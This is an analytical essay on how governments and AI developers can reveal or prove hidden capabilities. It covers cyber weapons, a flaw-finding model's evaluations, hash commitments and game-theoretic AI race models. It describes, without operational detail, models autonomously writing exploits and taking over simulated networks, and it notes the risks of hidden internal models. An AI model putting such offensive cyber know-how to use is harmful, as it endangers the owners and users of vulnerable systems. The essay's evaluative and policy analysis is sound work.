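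A false alarm can frighten a government as much as a real intrusion. If the government finds that it can't remove an opponent's access to its weapons, it may give way because it now knows how weak it is, or it may launch the weapons that still work before it loses those too. Fixing the problem restores the earlier balance of power, but the government has learned, or thinks it has, that its opponent was preparing to disarm it.

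These predictions come from reasoning about incentives, and they are hard to check because cyber operations and nuclear command systems are secret. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a later war-gaming study, says the literature did not yet show which paths from cyber access to nuclear instability were more likely. Gartzke and Lindsay say that secret access slightly raises a risk that remains very small. But they expected only a few states with mature intelligence agencies to be able to gain such access, and a frontier model that finds flaws cheaply might enable more states to do so.

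### When the capability is a model that finds flaws

A holder of many zero-days can reveal one and still have others. *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) proposes that a state privately tell its opponent about one flaw, let the opponent fix it, and rely on the opponent's fear of what else the state has. Because the message is private, the opponent could give in without public embarrassment.

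They argue that the opponent can be reasonably sure the remaining weapons are at least as damaging as the one revealed. That seems too confident, since a desperate state might reveal its best flaw and pretend to have more. They recognise that the method suits only states with large and varied arsenals, which a model like Mythos Preview might supply.

Some made-up numbers show how much difference a model could make. One holder has five zero-days in the software that a rival's power companies use, and no way to find more. Another has a model that finds 50 a month. Every month the companies fix 20 percent of the flaws still open, without knowing which ones either holder has. The small stock shrinks to about 1.3 flaws after six months even if its holder says nothing. The large one grows until repairs remove as many flaws as the model adds:

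long-run stock = flaws found per month / share fixed per month = 50 / 0.2 = 250.

If each holder discloses one flaw, the first loses 20 percent of its stock and the second loses 0.4 percent. The model finds a replacement in less than a day.

That comparison leaves out how the power companies respond. Suppose the disclosure alarms them, so they check all their software and start fixing 40 percent of open flaws a month. Suppose also that they might get a similar model of their own, which fixes four out of five newly found flaws before the holder can use them. The table shows each holder's average stock six months later.

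| What happens | Holder that started with 5 flaws | Holder that finds 50 a month |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 1.3 | 250 |
| One flaw disclosed, repair rate unchanged | 1.0 | 250 |
| One flaw disclosed, repair rate doubles | 0.2 | 131 |
| Repair rate doubles and the companies get a similar model | 0.2 or fewer | 35 |

The holder with the model disclosed one flaw and lost almost 120 to the repairs that followed. When the other side had a similar model, the holder lost about 215. A public announcement could have the same effect without disclosing any particular flaw, if it alarmed the companies enough.

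Whether this is a loss depends on the holder's aims. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to chosen organisations to speed up the repair of software flaws. A government that hoped to use the same model against foreign networks would have fewer options once those flaws were fixed.

The example's assumptions also favor the holder in some ways. It assumes that the model never runs out of flaws to find, although a program has a limited number. It treats each flaw as separate, but Neuman and Poznansky warn that several cyber weapons may use the same way into a system, so that revealing one ruins the others. An attack also requires more than a flaw. Borghard notes that truly destructive attacks can require a state to keep access to a particular network for an indefinite period, with a tool made for that target. A holder with 250 flaws might therefore still be unable to stop one city's pumps on a chosen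 day.

Rivals who see the model's results also learn that such a model can be built, which may persuade a government to fund a project it had thought hopeless. Thieves learn which company to target. Stealing the model's weights is more useful to them than stealing a single zero-day, because they can use the model to keep finding new ways into systems.

By Green and Long's conditions, showing the model is safer than showing any single flaw it finds, as long as rivals can't get a similar model. Rivals can fix a known flaw in days, but to counter the model they have to fix flaws faster than it finds them. If they can copy or steal the model within a few months, its owner loses much of that protection.

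### Revealing a capability during a crisis

Not everyone shares Long's doubts about revealing capabilities in a crisis. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 study by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes three situations in which doing so makes sense. Its model has an aggressor and a defender in a long rivalry in which both see one side's gain as the other's loss. Neither knows the other's full strength, and each revises its estimate when the other reveals something.

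A state that is much stronger than its rival realises may *reveal to substitute*, showing a new weapon instead of sending warships or bombers. This works only if the rival's intelligence services notice the display and draw the right conclusion, so Jensen and colleagues recommend reinforcing it with diplomacy and deliberate messages.

A state may *reveal to reduce risk* when the two sides are about equally strong and the rival's leader is gambling, perhaps because of economic decline or a power struggle at home. The display is meant to make that leader reconsider. A state may also *reveal to compensate* when its forces or equipment have done badly in another war. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off more new weapons than the United States because the fighting in Ukraine has lowered other countries' opinion of Russia's army.

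The study mainly uses hypothetical crises over Taiwan and in the South China Sea as illustrations, so it offers reasons why revealing a capability might work but little evidence that it has. Jensen and colleagues chose a formal model partly because states hide and exaggerate their power, which makes the historical record uneven. They also acknowledge that revealing a capability can cause escalation or give the adversary time to develop countermeasures.

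Revealing a capability in order to reduce risk looks like the weakest of their proposals. It draws on prospect theory, from psychology, according to which people take bigger gambles when they think they are losing. A leader in that position who learns that the military balance is even worse than it seemed might back down, but might equally gamble more.

Long's objection also applies to all three situations, because the rival can accept a settlement, fix the weakness and then go back on the deal. A government that gave way because of five zero-days, for example, can reopen the dispute once it has fixed them. Going back on the deal is harder if the other side has a model that keeps finding flaws, because the government would have to expect new ones, at least until it had a comparable model of its own.

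## How a holder can make its claim believable

A holder that can't safely reveal its methods can still persuade people by taking a step that would hurt a bluffer more than an honest developer, or by giving outsiders results to check. Anthropic did some of both when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by November outsiders had much more evidence than the company's own statements.

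### Four kinds of costly signal

Scholars of international relations used to recognise two kinds of costly signal. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study of threats of war, Quek (2020) distinguished four by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. The table adapts his four types to a developer trying to convince people that its model can take over the control software of a water pump.

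| Type of cost | When the developer pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it fails to make good | It promises to publish its evidence by a fixed date and damages its reputation if it doesn't |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens | It builds a test facility for outside inspectors |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever happens | It signs a contract to pay for inspections every year |
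| Reducible cost | Now, but it can earn the money back | It leaves a deposit with a neutral party, which returns the money if an independent laboratory confirms the capability |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI policy in 2023. Its examples include public promises to test models (tying hands), test facilities (sunk costs), long-term accounting for the chips in data centres (installment costs) and investment in models that are easier to interpret (reducible costs). Real actions usually combine several types. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost, according to Quek.

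In December 2017 Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory. Each participant saw one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and judged how likely the country was to carry out its threat. For three of the four types, a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. The fourth type, reducible costs, made it more believable even at 2. These were ordinary people judging whether an unnamed country would fight, so the result is only weak evidence of how a ministry would judge a claim about an AI model.

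For a claim about capability, the size of the payment matters less than whether a bluffer would have to pay more. Let V be what a developer gains if people believe it, t what the signal costs if the claim is true, and f what it costs if the claim is false. The signal separates honest developers from bluffers only when

t < V < f.

Suppose V, the gain from being believed, is $300 million. A $100 million donation to computer-security charities costs an honest developer and a bluffer the same, so the bluffer donates too and still gains $200 million. A $400 million deposit works better because the honest developer gets its money back and the bluffer loses it. But this depends on how accurate the laboratory's test is. If the laboratory wrongly passes a bluffer 40 percent of the time, the bluffer's average loss falls to $240 million, and bluffing is profitable again as long as people believe the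 developer from the day it pays the deposit.

A donation can still make a claim believable when the truth will come out soon. A bluffer that expects to be exposed within a month might gain only $20 million before then, so it wouldn't donate $100 million.

### Does withholding a model count?

Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos Preview to the public is weak evidence of what the model can do, even though the company gave up revenue, because a company with no such model gives up nothing when it declines to sell one. A useful signal should cost a bluffer more than an honest developer, and withholding a model does the opposite. Suppose general sales of a real model would bring in $400 million of profit in a year, and the publicity from calling it too dangerous to sell is worth $150 million. Withholding would then leave the honest developer $250 million worse off and the bluffer $150 million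 better off.

Withholding a model is better evidence of caution than of capability. Once outsiders have other reasons to believe the model is capable, they can judge its owner's caution by how much money the owner gave up to keep it away from criminals. In an earlier case, Anthropic held back its Claude chatbot until another company released a similarly capable product. CSET classed the cost of that delay as an installment cost.

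It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up by restricting its model in 2026. A developer short of computing power loses little by withholding a model that needs a lot of it, because it can run an older model on the same machines. If the new model would earn $10 an hour on those machines and the older one earns $9, withholding the new model costs the developer $1 an hour. The restriction may also have earned Anthropic goodwill in Washington, where it was offering to help officials assess the security risks of AI.

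Anthropic didn't withhold the model completely. It promised the chosen organisations up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it only had to supply computing power. Its $4 million in donations to open-source groups was a sunk cost, but a small one for a frontier developer.

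Anthropic also wrote in April that it eventually wanted customers to use similarly capable models at scale. By October, qualifying security professionals could apply for access to a successor, Mythos 5.1. The sacrifice therefore looks more like it delayed sales than lost them permanently, although customers who went to a rival in the meantime may not have come back.

### What Anthropic claimed in April

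Anthropic announced on April 7 that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the technical report, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model overnight for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine and had a complete, working attack by morning.

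The most striking comparison in the technical report used flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already repaired. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described the results as 181 "usable attacks", but a footnote in the report makes them sound less alarming. The test imitated one part of Firefox without the sandbox, a barrier that confines an attacker who has broken into that part. Against an ordinary copy of the browser, the attacker would also need a way past the sandbox.

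Anthropic also published a system card, a long account of the model's abilities and safety tests, in which it described "a striking leap" in test scores over Opus 4.6. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published such a card without putting the model on sale. In simulated attacks, the model took over a small corporate network with weak security but failed against an industrial plant, according to results from the card quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Mythos #2*.

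### Flaws that anyone could inspect

The easiest evidence to check was in public code, because a programmer can follow it without access to the model. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. OpenBSD compares the sequence numbers of incoming data by subtracting them. If an attacker sends a number about 2.1 billion away from the expected one, the subtraction overflows, the system treats the number as both below one limit and above another, and the machine crashes.

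Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, looked up the code and found a three-week-old fix among lines that were mostly 25 to 27 years old. He concluded, "There's enough smoke here that I believe there's a fire." His check confirmed that the flaw was real and had gone unrepaired for decades, but it couldn't confirm who or what had found it.

That gap matters more for a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The flaw gave an attacker complete control of certain servers. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview found it and wrote the attack with no human help after the first instruction. They added that an independent research company had used the older Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with human guidance. Mythos Preview's advance in this case was that it needed no guidance, and nobody can tell that from the repaired code.

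The technical report also contains admissions that an exaggerator might have left out, which make the rest of it somewhat easier to believe. Several standard defences happened to be missing where the FreeBSD flaw occurred. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, would be hard to turn into an attack. In several thousand scans of Linux, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it did not manage to exploit any of them that way. It did write attacks for users who already had an account on the machine.

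The repaired flaws were a small, nonrandom sample. When Anthropic made the announcement, software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws it had found. The researchers had also concentrated on memory-handling errors, partly because automatic tools can confirm them almost perfectly. Other kinds of flaws could be more serious or include more false alarms.

### Fingerprints of flaws that nobody could see

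The cryptographic fingerprints that Anthropic published for some of its unrepaired findings use a technique called a *hash commitment*. It works like this:

1. The company writes a report on a flaw and keeps it secret.
2. It runs the report through a public formula, in this case SHA-3, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the report produces a completely different string.
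3. It publishes the string, or hash.
4. Once the maintainers have repaired the flaw, the company publishes the report.
5. Anyone can run the report through the same formula. If the result matches the earlier string, the company had that exact text when it published the string.

The method relies on two properties of the formula. Nobody can work backward from the string to the report, so attackers learn nothing useful. The company also can't prepare two reports and choose between them later, because nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same string. With the version of SHA-3 that Anthropic used in April, finding such a pair by general search would take about 2¹¹² (5 × 10³³) attempts.

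A commitment to a short, predictable text is easier to break. If the secret were only a program's name, a rival could run every likely name through the formula and look for a match. The holder can prevent this by adding random characters to the text, though a long technical report would be hard to guess even without them.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Releasing a file that matches its hash removes that doubt, but the file might still describe a minor flaw or one that a human expert found. Readers also can't tell how many times the model tried and failed, because nobody publishes hashes for failed attempts.

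A dishonest company could also publish a thousand hashes and later open only the ten that turned out well. Anthropic reduced this risk by promising to publish the documents behind every hash in its April report, at most 135 days after telling the affected maintainers about each flaw. It could still delay publication by waiting to contact the maintainers. The April report also listed only 15 hashes, compared with the thousands of flaws claimed.

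Anthropic later built a public ledger of hash commitments, its coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026), which had 7,349 entries by November 2. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list with a note, so outsiders can count the withdrawn commitments. The dates are less reliable because Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. Outsiders can prove a date only if they saved a copy of the ledger at the time.

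### Partners and British testers

Giving the model to other organisations was riskier for Anthropic than publishing hashes, because their engineers would see if it failed. On May 22, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

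The Mozilla comparison is more informative than the total because it shows how the new model and an older one performed on much the same software. It isn't a controlled experiment, though, since Mozilla's engineers may have searched harder the second time. Anthropic also chose the partners, paid for their early use with credits and selected which results to report, and partners that found little had no obvious reason to publicize it.

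The AI Security Institute chose its own tasks and published the failures. Its simpler tests were puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

The institute's harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. With only 10 attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, assuming the attempts were independent.

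The model began with access to the network, so the test didn't measure whether it could get in from outside, and nobody was defending the network. The model never completed a separate simulation of an industrial site, called Cooling Tower. It got stuck among the site's ordinary computers, so the result was little evidence of its skill with industrial machinery. By May, according to Anthropic, the institute had recorded the model completing both simulations, so a government that had treated the April failure as a limit on the model would have been wrong within weeks.

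Both simulations test whether the model can combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack, which a list of repaired flaws can't show. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability worried Anthropic most. Mythos Preview also came first on two new academic tests of this ability, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, although Anthropic had supported the development of both.

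### The sceptics' objections

In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, Davi Ottenheimer, who writes about computer security, went through the 244-page system card. He found the word "thousands" once, and it referred to transcripts Anthropic had reviewed. The cybersecurity section contained no count of zero-days, no list of identified flaws and no false-alarm rate. The claim of thousands of flaws came from the announcement and the technical report. His complaint was fair, because without a false-alarm rate, a reader in April couldn't tell whether the model had found thousands of flaws or produced thousands of plausible mistakes.

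Other sceptics asked whether the model's abilities were unusual. AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding software flaws, gave small, cheap, openly available models the sections of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. It reported that several of the models recognised them. If such models can do this, withholding Mythos Preview protects people less than it seems to.

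But AISLE had made the small models' task easier by picking out the relevant code for them. Suppose a model always recognises a real flaw but also flags 5 percent of sound sections. In a program with 20,000 sections and one serious flaw, it would raise about a thousand false alarms, and somebody would have to check them all. Anthropic's method also narrowed the search, by telling each copy of the model to focus on a different file, so the two tests differ less than they first appear to. AISLE's result is a good reason to doubt that only Mythos Preview could spot these flaws, but it is weak evidence about whether small models could find them in a whole program and write the attacks.

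Critics also accused Anthropic of marketing. David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, warned about the company's credibility. Anthropic's claim is a tied-hands signal because making a false claim could hurt its reputation, but that risk exists only for claims that others can show to be false. If maintainers had found that most of the reported flaws did not exist, Anthropic would have been caught. Its claim that a general release would be too dangerous is much safer to make, because if no wave of attacks follows, the company can say that its restrictions worked.

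### What later checks found

In May, Anthropic published some of the numbers that Ottenheimer had found missing. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were both real and that serious, so the model overstated the danger fairly often.

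By November, the dashboard covered every level of severity and included findings by Claude models other than Mythos Preview.

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that check | 3,225 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

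The firms judged 94 percent of what they checked to be real, but they checked only 17 percent of the candidates, and Anthropic had hired them. The 629 repairs are harder to dispute, because the people who maintain the software decided the flaws were worth fixing.

The models' critical ratings were their least reliable. Of the ledger findings that the firms reviewed, the models had rated 302 critical. The firms agreed with 170 of those ratings and lowered most of the others one level, to high.

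Ottenheimer thought the small number of repairs was damning. In May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, while paying customers had used another of its models, Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. To him this looked like "pressure to pay for protection". Anthropic said that companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects mostly depend on volunteers, some of whom had asked it to send reports more slowly. That explanation seems plausible. The dispute is about whether Anthropic helped enough, and the slow repairs are poor evidence that the flaws were imaginary.

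In July, Anthropic reported that it had used Mythos Preview to discover an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents. A result like this suits a holder that wants to prove its skill, because cryptographers can check the mathematics themselves. Anthropic could also publish the attack without helping criminals, because it didn't affect systems in everyday use. But cryptographers still have to take the company's word for how much of the work the model did.

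### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI had made a similar decision seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It published samples and a much smaller version but withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked on GPT-2.

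OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. Also in August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model the same size as the full GPT-2. They estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a similar attempt in June but decided not to release his model after talking to OpenAI. In November OpenAI released the full version and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

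The replications supported OpenAI's claim about what such a model could do, but also made withholding the model less useful. They did not show whether it was dangerous. The lack of visible misuse may mean that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, or that people who wanted to mislead others already had easier ways to do it. Critics could still remember the episode as a false alarm, which would make it harder for a developer to be believed when making a similar claim later.

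Withholding GPT-2 also cost OpenAI little in lost sales, since the company wasn't yet selling access to its language models. Anthropic had a large business in 2026 and probably gave up more. The bigger difference is in what outsiders could check. In 2019 they could read the samples and judge the writing fluent, but fluent writing isn't harmful in itself. In 2026, anyone who doubted Anthropic could look at a repaired flaw in OpenBSD and see how an attacker would have used it to crash a machine.

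## How hidden capabilities change the speed and safety of a race

A developer that proves its model is powerful also shows its rivals how far behind they are. The rivals may respond by working faster, skipping safety tests or giving up. If the developer keeps the model secret, they can't respond to it, but they may take risks because they fear a lead that doesn't exist. Researchers have used three mathematical models to examine whether disclosure or secrecy is more dangerous, and the results seem at first to conflict.

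### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

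A team's payoff is 1 if it builds an AI that works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, its payoff is 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins. When e is 1, each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by a gap Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its average payoff is (1 − e)s. The second team has nothing to gain from overtaking when s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives the leader's safety:

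s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity at 0.8, a leader with a gap of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent chance of disaster. If the gap is only 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. Halving enmity to 0.4 would raise safety in the closer race to 0.5.

### Why knowing more can be worse

A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the stronger it is, because it is more likely to win anyway. A team that doesn't even know its own capability can't tell whether it is in a close race. If capabilities vary widely, a small cut in safety will rarely change who wins, so the team keeps its precautions.

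The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to compare the risk of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, the more capable team always wins, and it takes risks only if its own capability is low. The winner is therefore dangerous only if both teams have low capability. When capabilities are public, two highly capable teams will also cut safety if their capabilities are close. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 cuts the chance that both teams have low capability to a quarter, but only about halves the chance that their capabilities are close. Making capabilities public is therefore much more dangerous than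 keeping them private in the third row.

The bottom row shows that making capabilities public can also be safer. With enmity at 0.5, a gap of 0.5 is enough for the leader to choose complete safety, but only if the leader knows the gap.

Publicity is more dangerous when there are more competitors, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent.

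These results depend heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins, because under that rule even the smallest cut in safety can decide a close race. Every precaution in the model also slows a team down, although in practice a safety test can save time by finding a fault early. Teams in the model choose only once and can't respond to what the others do.

The safest case, in which no developer knows its own capabilities or its rivals', is the least realistic today. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A frontier developer in 2026 has test results for its own models, so it knows something about its own capabilities even if it keeps those results secret from its rivals.

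### When the weaker side can get lucky

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this model but let luck play a part. Two states are racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each has a capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety, and what remains is its performance, k. State i's chance of beating state j is

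exp(m kᵢ) / (exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ)).

The number m is the race's *decisiveness*, or how much a small lead in performance matters. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 5 and 98 percent when m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

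In this model, revealing capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how far apart the states turn out to be. If the gap is large, they compete less, because the weaker state has little to gain by cutting safety and the stronger one can take precautions and still stay ahead. States that find they are close both cut safety, because a little extra performance could decide the race.

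When decisiveness is low, the first effect is stronger, so the race is safer if capabilities are public. When both decisiveness and enmity are high, the second effect can be stronger, in which case the race is safer if capabilities are private. In the main numerical example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private capabilities become safer at m = 6, where a lead of 0.2 gives a 77 percent chance of winning. As in the earlier model, states that know only their own capability are never safer than states that know nothing.

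The order switches because states respond at different speeds as luck becomes more important. States that know they are closely matched cut safety only because a small lead could decide the race, so they quickly restore their precautions. A state that knows only that it is weak still expects to face a stronger rival, so it changes its behavior more slowly.

Making capabilities public may add little risk even in a very decisive race. As m becomes very large, the model approaches the 2013 model, which gives a risk of about 49.5 percent in the numerical example whether capabilities are private or public. With a wider range of capabilities, the risks in the two cases can differ greatly, as the earlier table shows.

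Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply the model to the race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race might not have happened if the Soviets had backed up their claims, but they had nothing to back them up with. Because the United States responded by building more missiles, the case is better evidence that an unverified boast can speed up a rival than that it makes the rival careless.

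In a second version of the model, the loser's precautions matter too. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. Suppose the states know nothing about capabilities, enmity is 0.9, and the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety. Each state's safety is then 55 percent of what it would be if only the winner could cause a disaster, provided it wouldn't have been at the maximum in that case. This version seems closer to AI development, because a developer can have an accident with a model it hasn't released, whether or not it is winning.

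The states in this model can't choose to spy, disclose or make an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that information could have different effects if the states could watch each other over time and adjust.

### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study that situation for two firms that care only about profit, and ask when they would slow down without being forced to. They published the paper in September, shortly after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development.

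Each firm can change its development speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability, A, grows at that speed. A *safety threshold*, representing progress in safety research and in institutions' readiness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only if at least one firm's capability is above the threshold, and the risk can grow with the distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

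Until then, firm i earns profits at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ).

Here α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two firms that race forever with two that advance exactly as fast as the threshold, which they call *pacing*. Racing firms face a risk that may change as they go, so the model converts it into a single constant rate, the *effective hazard* λ_eff, that would make racing worth the same. Firms that start together at the threshold can sustain pacing only if

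λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. Profits grow at a rate of α − β if both firms race, but at only g times that rate if both pace. Pacing is therefore worth at least as much as racing when the hazard cancels out this extra growth.

With g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the extra growth is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If time is in years, a hazard of 0.1 means about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster in a year. At any hazard below 0.1, either firm would do better by racing than by pacing forever, whatever its rival did. So firms in this example, which count only their own lost profits, would run a risk that most governments would find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

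A second cutoff is at (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 in this example. Between 0.10 and 0.15, firms may either pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Pacing would be better for both, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing just loses ground. Above 0.15, racing forever is no longer stable, because a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival doesn't.

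When safety progresses faster, firms lose less by pacing. If g rises to 0.8, the first cutoff falls from 0.1 to 0.04. But firms already far above the threshold may keep racing, because during a pause they would lose growth and still be exposed to disaster until safety caught up.

### How a deployment lag helps a cheat

So far, each firm can always see how capable the other is. In a later part of the paper, there is a fixed deployment lag, L, before a firm deploys a new model. Until then, the model earns nothing, endangers nobody and is hidden from the rival.

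The firms can still keep each other in check if each paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with the other doing the same, and races forever once it sees otherwise. But a firm that cheats can race for a period L before its rival finds out. By then the cheater has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can't close because both are now going at full speed. A longer lag makes the lead bigger and cheating more tempting.

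The size of the effect depends on how risky racing is. The next table uses the same values of g, α and β. It also assumes that firms discount future profits at 0.4 a year and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

| Hazard per year while racing | Longest lag at which both firms will pace |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | None: they won't pace even with no lag |
| 0.105 | About 4 months |
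| 0.11 | About 9 months |
| 0.12 | About 20 months |
| 0.14 | About 5 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.12, for example, pacing is worth 3.33 times a firm's initial yearly profit. Cheating is worth 3.26 times that profit with a one-year lag and 3.45 times with a three-year lag, so a three-year lag is enough to break the arrangement.

Short lags make little difference in this example. A lag of six weeks raises the hazard needed for pacing from 0.100 to about 0.102, and a lag of six months raises it to about 0.107. But in this model, a firm's top speed never changes. If a hidden AI model speeds up its owner's research, a few weeks of cheating could produce a much larger lead.

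The assumption that hidden models are harmless is also doubtful. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a company's internal models often have access to the systems that train its next ones. A malicious employee, or an outsider working with one, could misuse these internal models. If racing in secret put a firm at risk immediately, cheating would be less attractive than Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests, but the public would be in danger before anyone outside the firm knew.

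A more basic limitation is the model's assumption that each firm eventually sees its rival's true capability and that both know where the safety threshold is. Real developers have to rely on partial proofs and tests that may be wrong. A firm that mistakes a rival's boast for real progress might start a race with a rival that was pacing.

### The gap between internal and released models

According to Delaney and colleagues, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from February 24, 2026. The public learned about the model six weeks later. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Outside testers had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, so OpenAI had it internally for at least that long.

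These figures suggest that the lag has shortened, but they don't measure quite the same thing. The GPT-4 and GPT-5 figures count the time until the public could use the models. Anthropic's six weeks ended with an announcement and published test results. Most outsiders still couldn't try the model then, so the lag lasted longer for any rival that didn't believe the results.

In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck guesses that working inside an AI company is currently as useful as seeing about 2.5 months into the future. He counts only information that would help make AI safer, and says company staff he asked gave a similar median estimate. He thinks insiders now have little head start on capabilities alone, because competition makes companies release models quickly. He gives OpenAI's o1, which the company kept secret for ten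 months, as an earlier exception.

Buck thinks the gap could widen again, and so do Delaney and colleagues. A company well ahead of its rivals is under less pressure to release its best model, and may not want to sell them a model that would speed up their research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear view on this, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only 20 percent expected a public release. One thought companies would hold back their strongest model and use it to train cheaper ones for sale. The views of 20 people are weak evidence of what companies will do, but a company that did hold back its best model could spend years looking less capable than it was.

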